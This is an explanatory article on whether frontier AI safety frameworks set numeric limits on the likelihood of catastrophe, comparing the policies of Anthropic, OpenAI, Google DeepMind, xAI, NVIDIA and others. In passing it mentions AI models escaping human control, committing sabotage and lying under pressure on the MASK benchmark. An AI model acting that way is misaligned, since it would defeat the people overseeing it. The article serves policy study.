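# Numeric limits on the likelihood of catastrophe in frontier AI safety policies

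## What is a numeric limit on likelihood?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers accept that such a model might one day help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or might escape human control. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and reduce such catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic (2023), the company behind Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey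 by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

METR describes the common aim of the frameworks as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". That phrase can mean a number, like those regulators have set for aircraft and nuclear plants, or a judgment that the company makes case by case. A reader of the policy cannot always tell which the company means.

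### Risk and risk tolerance

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also prefer it for frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The main alternative, from the general standard ISO 31000, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good ones.

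The definition needs both halves. A model that could in principle help kill a million people poses little risk if nobody who wants to do that can get access to it. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely that was.

Likelihood and severity can each be stated in words or figures. A likelihood may be a probability such as 2%, a band such as 1–5%, or a word such as "unlikely". A severity may be a death toll, a range of death tolls, or the word "severe". The international vocabulary of risk management, ISO 31073 (reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management*, 2022), defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", whether described in general terms or mathematically, and uses "probability" only for a number between 0 and 1.

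A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation says it will accept, in words or numbers. For example, "We deploy only if the risk is low" is a risk tolerance in words. A numeric likelihood limit is a risk tolerance that sets a maximum probability, frequency or expected loss. Much of the literature uses "risk threshold" for either, so a "risk threshold" may not include a number.

### The three forms

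The simplest form specifies an event, a period and the maximum probability of the event in that period, such as 1% per year. The period matters because the risk accumulates. If the chance stays at 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. A limit can also apply to a change in probability. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

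A frequency is a number of events per unit of time, for example one per thousand years. For rare events it is almost the same as a probability, since one event per thousand years implies a yearly chance just under 0.1%. The two differ more as events become common, and a frequency such as two cyberattacks a year is above 1, the highest possible probability.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, from probability, a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. It illustrates probability with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and that degree of confidence is called "probability 0.632". The person can then use the same scale for a horse race that will take place only once.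 An AI catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency, so a limit on its likelihood would have to be either a probability in this sense or a frequency derived from a model.

The third form is an expected loss: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, added up over all outcomes. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and harms x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

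An expected loss combines many scenarios into one figure. For example, a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 20% yearly chance of 5 deaths give 10 + 1 = 11 expected deaths a year. It also puts a biological risk and a cyber risk on the same scale if both can be measured in deaths or dollars.

Multiplying probability by consequence gives a single figure, which can be the same for a rare disaster and a common mishap. Kaplan and Garrick therefore call it misleading to define risk as this product. They prefer to define it as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing the probability of suffering at least any given amount of damage. A limit can likewise cap the probability at several levels of harm, for example at most a 1% yearly chance of 100 or more deaths and at most a 0.01% yearly chance of 10,000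 or more. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators who limit deaths use several such pairs of probability and death toll much more often than a single pair.

### A definition made for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), mostly the work of the nonprofit SaferAI, adapts these ideas to AI developers. It defines a risk tolerance as a well-characterised level of risk that should not be exceeded, and allows two ways of expressing it. The preferred form is "probability times severity per unit of time", such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. For harms whose severity is hard to quantify, the developer instead describes the harmful scenario in words and sets a numeric limit on its probability, such as a cap of 10% per year on the chance that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

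In this second version, only the severity is described in words, and the probability is still a number. A company that promised to keep catastrophe "very unlikely" would satisfy neither version.

The preferred version can be read in two ways. Probability times severity is an expected loss, but the illustration pairs a probability with a given amount of damage. Elsewhere, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an invented limit of 1% per year for economic damage of $500 million, which multiplies out to an expected loss of $5 million a year. A model with a 20% yearly chance of causing $400 million in damage, and no chance of causing more, has an expected loss of $80 million a year. It would exceed the limit read as an expected loss, but it would comply if the limit covers only damage of $500 million or more. Either reading gives a numeric limit, so the ambiguity affects what a developer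 could do under the limit but not whether it has one.

In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer explicitly set its risk tolerance in either of these ways.

### An estimate is not a limit

A limit is the largest risk that is acceptable, as distinct from an estimate of how large the risk is. In the terms of ISO 31073, risk analysis produces the estimate, risk criteria supply the standard, and risk evaluation compares them. An estimate is acceptable or unacceptable only relative to a limit. For example, a yearly probability of 0.3% is acceptable under a limit of 1% but not under a limit of 0.1%.

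A developer can publish estimates of risk without publishing a limit, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI will deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is within "acceptable levels", but the framework does not give those levels as probabilities. Even if OpenAI released all its estimates, an outsider could not work out how much worse they would have to be before the company held a model back. Similarly, Anthropic has been committed since February 2026 to publishing reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but that commitment does not require it to stop at a particular figure.

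Conversely, a company could promise to keep the yearly chance of some catastrophe below 1% but never release its calculation. The public could then hold the company to that figure but couldn't check whether it had been met. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever estimate it got is acceptable.

### Capability thresholds and severity anchors

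Instead of a numeric limit, most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks. One of Anthropic's, from version 2.2 of its policy, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains that ability is an indirect proxy for risk, but developers can measure it more easily than they can estimate risk. Ability leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. It also leaves out how the model is released. Two equally able models carry different risks if anyone can download one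 while the other runs under close monitoring.

Capability thresholds and numeric limits are not rivals, though. A developer can derive the first from the second. Campos and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Set the risk tolerance.
2. Build a risk model, a step-by-step scenario that leads from something the AI can do to actual harm, with a probability for each step.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the tolerance, and the strength of safeguards that would bring it back under.

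Once any two of the tolerance, the ability level and the safeguards are fixed, the third follows. The invented limit above is part of an example of this kind, in which a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must maintain a given level of security to keep the risk of the $500 million damage below 1% per year. The 60% measures ability, the $500 million measures harm, and only the 1% is a likelihood. Without the risk limit at the end, the rule would still look precise, but nobody could tell from it how much risk the developer is prepared to run. According to a footnote in the paper, establishing such links between ability and risk remains difficult with current methods.

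A severity anchor is a stated size of harm, such as a number of deaths or dollars, that defines a catastrophe without limiting how likely it may be. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 100, but the company can use both without contradiction because an anchor only sorts harms by size.

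### Two risks compared

Suppose model A brings a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and model B brings a 10% yearly chance of an accident that kills 100. Each has an expected loss of 10 deaths a year, but over ten years the chance of at least one accident is about 1% for A and about 65% for B. The table applies five possible rules, all invented for this comparison, to both models.

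| Rule | Risk A: 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths | Risk B: 10% chance of 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 20 deaths a year | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Expected loss of at most 5 deaths a year | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| At most a 1% yearly chance of 100 or more deaths | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| At most a 0.01% yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Over the limit | Within the limit |
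| Severity anchor: a catastrophe is 1,000 or more deaths | Counts as a catastrophe | Does not count |

An expected-loss limit treats A and B the same. The probability limits distinguish between them, and which risk they rule out depends on the death toll the developer chooses. All four limits determine whether each risk is acceptable, but the anchor in the last row does not. It covers A but not B, and it would cover A whether the yearly chance were one in a billion or 50%. At 50%, the expected loss would be 5,000 deaths a year.

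A framework, code or law sets a numeric limit on likelihood if it gives a number for the likelihood or expected loss above which the risk becomes unacceptable. A band such as 1–5% counts if its upper end is binding, and so does a cap on how far a model may raise a probability. Terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "material" do not count. Neither do benchmark scores, severity anchors or estimates with no stated consequence, however precise they are. A probability that triggers only a further review does not count either, because a developer could exceed it, hold the review and carry on.

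## Do developers' frameworks say how likely a catastrophe may be?

By that test, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no numeric limit on the likelihood of a catastrophe in their current frameworks. Each company has a risk acceptance criterion, which it uses to judge whether an assessed risk is acceptable. But each criterion depends on a word such as "acceptable", "sufficiently" or "justified", and people inside the company decide what that word means in a given case. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a numeric limit, because several of its thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This phrase describes an expected loss, but Google DeepMind does not quantify it.

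Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. OpenAI uses two documents, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 15, 2025) and the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026). When it added the second, OpenAI (2026) described the first as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

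| Framework | Words that mark a risk as acceptable | Who judges | Probability, frequency or expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a comparison with competitors plays a major role | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 15, 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; what remains is within "acceptable levels" | OpenAI, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group | The company estimates probability but states no maximum |
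| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | The increase in likelihood of harm is down to "an acceptable level" | "The appropriate governance function" | "Likelihood" and "expected harm", both without figures |

These companies use numbers for other things. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. It will treat AI research as automated if its models can replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost. It has set no figure for the chance of catastrophe that would require it to stop.

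*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI brief, reproduces key passages from the February 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta treated a model as critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Microsoft considered the "marginal capability uplift" over tools already available, and Amazon looked for "material" uplift over public research and existing tools such as internet search. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. These passages define dangerous abilities rather than acceptable risks, and none contains a probability. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework as of October 2025, including xAI and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. They do not quote those two, so the brief does not show whether either sets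 a limit.

### "Expected harm" at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind starts by testing a model for dangerous abilities. Its framework lists Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Since April 2026 it has also listed lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of these levels. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk.

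A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company uses the same phrase for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, provisionally, for manipulation. A footnote explains that "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the yearly probabilities of various attacks in that baseline world, q₁, q₂ and so on their probabilities once the model is available, and x₁, x₂ and so on the harm each would do. The additional expected harm is then

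(q₁ − p₁)x₁ + (q₂ − p₂)x₂ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)xₙ.

Google DeepMind gives no values for these terms and no total that the sum must reach.

The phrase "at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that severe harm begins at 1,000 deaths, and that a model doubles the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The additional expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If "severe" describes the expected harm, the model is far from reaching the level, and would have to add ten percentage points to the yearly chance of that attack to reach it. If "severe" describes the attacks whose expected harm is counted, all 10 expected deaths count, and the model may well have reached the level. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would leave very large risks below the level. But on the second reading, even the smallest increase would qualify unless there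 is also a minimum size, which Google DeepMind does not specify.

Even with a figure, this would be a capability threshold and not a limit. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level can still be released once it has safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. At that stage, Google DeepMind will call its safeguards adequate if "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release "has been reduced to an acceptable level". This closely resembles the template from Koessler and colleagues, in which a likelihood must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points, but Google DeepMind uses "an acceptable level" instead of a number.

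To decide what risk is acceptable once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often similar incidents have happened. It doesn't weight these considerations, so two assessors could agree on the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts. The company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and it argues against stronger security at the cyber level partly because that would hinder innovation. The acceptable level therefore seems to depend both on the risk and on how much reducing it further would hinder innovation.

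In an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) advertised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The framework makes this determination an explicit step but does not state the standard for it. Who applies the standard therefore matters, but the framework names only "the appropriate governance function". In a review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member objects that the company does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also finds no practical explanation of the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, which is all that separates the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

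### OpenAI's "acceptable levels"

OpenAI is firmer in one respect, because it will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds its acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. It therefore has a limit but has not disclosed it.

The older Preparedness Framework also doesn't specify how much risk may remain. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. But even strict, detailed requirements for safeguards can leave the acceptable level of remaining risk undefined. For example, a rule that every car must have airbags and anti-lock brakes does not set an acceptable number of road deaths.

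In the newer framework, OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins". Its example concerns capability thresholds. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed one, it treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests of Astra, an upcoming model, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. This is a cautious way to handle doubt about what a model can do, but it does not settle how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with the model, or how high that likelihood may be before OpenAI has to hold the model back.

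OpenAI promises to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If OpenAI had a numeric limit, one obvious condition would be that the estimated risk had risen above it. Without a limit, OpenAI has to work out the conditions again for each model.

### How Anthropic dropped "below acceptable levels"

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a limit on risk but did not put a number on it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) refers to a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic put that phrase into practice through AI Safety Levels, which were groups of safeguards. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to have the next group in place or pause.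 In effect, a risk was acceptable once the required safeguards were in place, whatever probability of catastrophe remained.

Anthropic had already retreated from some of its other figures. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and the next capability threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a looser requirement for informal estimates, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. The sixfold figure concerned model scale rather than the likelihood of harm, but the reason for dropping it would apply at least as strongly to a probability.

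Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels and split its safeguards into two lists, which remain in version 3.4. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. For example, it will maintain its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

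Most of the language about likelihood is in the recommendations. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely later on. Once AI can automate AI research, developers should also show that their models are "unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". These would be numeric limits if numbers replaced "significantly", "substantially" and "unlikely", but they would limit Anthropic only if it chose to follow them. The company expects to meet the first two but doesn't guarantee that it will.

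Anthropic commits to assessing, in each risk report, the risk that remains after safeguards, and to explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Under this approach, the acceptable level of risk can rise with a model's expected benefits, so no single number can express it. A company could also set a maximum probability and weigh risks against benefits only below it, but Anthropic has not done so. Anthropic does not quantify severity either. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

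Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Government action had been slow, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

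These reasons reflected a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This objection applies to any absolute ceiling on risk that a company adopts alone, whether in words or in figures. A promise to stay below a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would expose Anthropic to the same competitive pressure as a promise to stay below "acceptable levels". The 1% promise would also be harder to reinterpret under that pressure.

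GovAI's reviewers reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but became more positive after a closer look. Their main worry was that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. Such a deployment would have drawn heavy public scrutiny under the old policy, and they expect less if Anthropic admits in a risk report that the risk is too high and defends deploying anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency, and they pointed out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

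GovAI's reviewers, however, doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Since October 2024 a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds without equivalent measures, so the ceiling had always been conditional. Under the old rules, the company also had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission would bring costly safeguards or a pause. In the reviewers' view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the footnote, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option, because the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

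That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not make up for what was removed from the policy. Although version 2.2 gave no number, an employee or a journalist could use one of its sentences to challenge the company on whether a given model's risk was below the acceptable level. Under version 3.0, they would instead have to ask whether Anthropic has explained itself well enough, and the company can answer yes while also reporting a high risk.

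Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the old promise or adding a maximum probability of catastrophe. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In May it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In July it redefined the threshold for automated AI research and changed who sees which parts of a risk report.

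Anthropic keeps a conditional version of the promise in an appendix. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary. The company warns that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

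In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can pause releases without a numeric limit or a standing promise to do so. But without a numeric limit for stopping, Anthropic's policy also has no probability of catastrophe below which the company may resume.

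In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the risk depends on what developers and societies do (Amodei, 2026). This view is compatible with a numeric limit, because a company can promise to keep a probability below some figure only if its own choices affect that probability.

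### When competitors set the baseline

The footnote in Anthropic's old policy is a marginal-risk clause. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds over a baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. But they object to using competitors' models as the baseline, because it would rise each time a competitor released a more dangerous model, while a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would not.

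At least six of the thirteen organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. The practice had spread quickly. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks, but both added one in 2025.

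OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but it alone decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

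Google DeepMind's framework uses two baselines. It defines misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A model could therefore cross a misuse threshold and still be acceptable because competitors had already released equally dangerous models.

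Under Meta's 2025 wording, a model is critical only when the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that the other's model would make the scenario possible anyway, and neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the phrase.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic may still justify a decision partly by the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If it does so when the industry poses a high risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute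 terms, however small its own contribution. These rules make the comparison more visible than the old footnote did, but they do not cap the risk the company may accept on that basis.

The argument for such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may cost a great deal and protect nobody. Anthropic wrote in its old policy that, in that case, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Williams and colleagues accept that this seems intuitively reasonable, but they doubt that a company could verify it. The company would have to establish that the other model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, and competitors do not publish everything about either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether even its own model had passed a threshold.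 A company under commercial pressure may also be inclined to underrate its competitors' safeguards.

Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if the attacker knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have complementary strengths. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, each additional unsafe model exposes more users. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the total risk, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

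Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but they do so to keep safety standards from falling. In European transport regulation, a principle known by the French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A clause that lets a company relax its safety measures when a competitor is careless instead allows the competitor's failures to lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

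They describe two ways in which standards could erode. One careless developer could trigger a sudden drop as the others follow, or many small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. As an example of the second, suppose that the models already on the market carry a 0.2% yearly chance of some catastrophe, and that every developer accepts a release if it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the current total. After ten releases the chance could be 1.2%, six times what it was, although every developer had kept to its rule. A company that put a figure on "small" or "meaningfully" would have a numeric limit of this kind, which caps how far a model may raise a probability, and could still contribute to a steady rise in the total risk. To prevent the rise, developers would need a fixed baseline or a cap on the total. With a cap of 0.5%, the fourth release in this example would exceed the limit.

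## What do the numbers in the frameworks measure?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not cap the probability of a catastrophe, but figures are common in safety frameworks and in the test reports that accompany them. Some resemble numeric limits but do not limit the likelihood of harm in the world. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to have two percentages as its "risk acceptance criteria", and the chipmaker NVIDIA multiplies likelihood by severity. Anthropic came fairly close to such a limit when it specified how much a model could help people plan a biological attack while the risk stayed acceptable.

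Severity anchors need the least explanation. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) quoted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which uses an anchor of 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses much the same anchor. California's definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but gives no figure for either term.

### xAI's test cutoffs

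The same framework set two cutoffs for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Both cutoffs dated from August 2025, when xAI published an earlier version of the framework and advertised its "quantitative thresholds".

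Each of xAI's cutoffs was a maximum frequency, like a numeric likelihood limit, but it applied to a model's responses in a test. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, the "response rate" is the share of queries that the model answered when it should have refused. The risk also depends on who sends such queries in real life, how often they try again and what they can do with an answer. If every rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one.

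MASK has even less to do with catastrophe. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that it is almost unrelated to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes great harm by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. xAI also made an exception to its MASK criterion when it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, although the criterion did not allow for exceptions, as the same post points out. xAI argued that the model's MASK results were no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant.

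In December 2025 xAI was planning to add more cutoffs, but it dropped both existing ones in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026). The company now says that it estimates "the probability and severity of harm" and proceeds only if the risks are acceptable, which it decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's policy is therefore based more on the probability of harm than it used to be, but it no longer includes a number that could stop a release.

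### Likelihood and severity scores

Risk managers often rate likelihood and severity on short scales and combine the ratings in a grid. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe NVIDIA's version, which adds a third rating for how hard a hazard is to notice in time. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it adopted the method, but it planned to use it on any of its models that acquired dangerous abilities. Each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64:

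frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". The other four ratings are each 0.5, 1 or 2, where 2 is the worst. A highly probable hazard that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

In NVIDIA's example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a score of 49. The company then blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output, lowering the score to 5. No combination of the ratings gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, for instance 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2). If the three safeguards cut the frequency rating to 1, the speed of onset to 1 and the detectability rating to 0.5, the score is 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5.

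Simkin and colleagues do not give a highest acceptable score. Even if they did, it would not be a numeric limit on likelihood, because the four frequency ratings do not correspond to probabilities. If "very low" meant a yearly chance of one in a million and "high" meant one in ten, the second chance would be 100,000 times the first, but the score would only quadruple. The severity rating also leaves out the number of people harmed, so a permanent, instantaneous failure gets the top rating whether it deletes one customer's files or kills thousands of people.

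NVIDIA designed the scores for comparing risks across models. Simkin and colleagues write that engineers gain more from such comparisons than from the exact size of a single risk, which offers little insight because people perceive risks differently. Ratings may be good enough for comparison, but a higher score for one hazard than another doesn't show whether either is small enough to accept.

NVIDIA also sorts whole models into five risk tiers according to their intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Frontier models fall into the highest tier, which requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. The tier determines who has to approve the model, but not how much risk the committee should accept. NVIDIA's percentages are confidence levels for the test results it publishes with a model. It suggests a level of 95–99%,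 which measures how sure the company is of a test result, so 99% confidence does not mean a 1% chance of harm.

Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, describes likelihood and severity only in words. It rates the likelihood of discriminatory summaries of job applicants' résumés as "high" because there is a large body of research on this harm. The research is evidence that the harm is real, but it's a poor guide to how often it happens. For the use of its models to write malware, Cohere rates the severity as "high to very high" and the likelihood as "low" in business settings, where employers typically control what staff do with their systems. It calls the ratings illustrative and says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. Its chart of likelihood and severity does not mark any combination as unacceptable.

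In its February 2026 framework, Microsoft also considers how severe and how likely each scenario is, and uses these judgments to guide its testing.

### Anthropic's uplift multiples

Anthropic attached numbers to acceptable risk in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, rather than in its policy. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift multiple is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, and Anthropic reports the uplift as 2.53×.

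According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5× or more would create "significant additional risk", while 2.8× or less "would keep risk at acceptable levels". At the time, the company's policy still committed it to keeping risks below acceptable levels, and 2.8× is probably the closest it came to defining those levels numerically.

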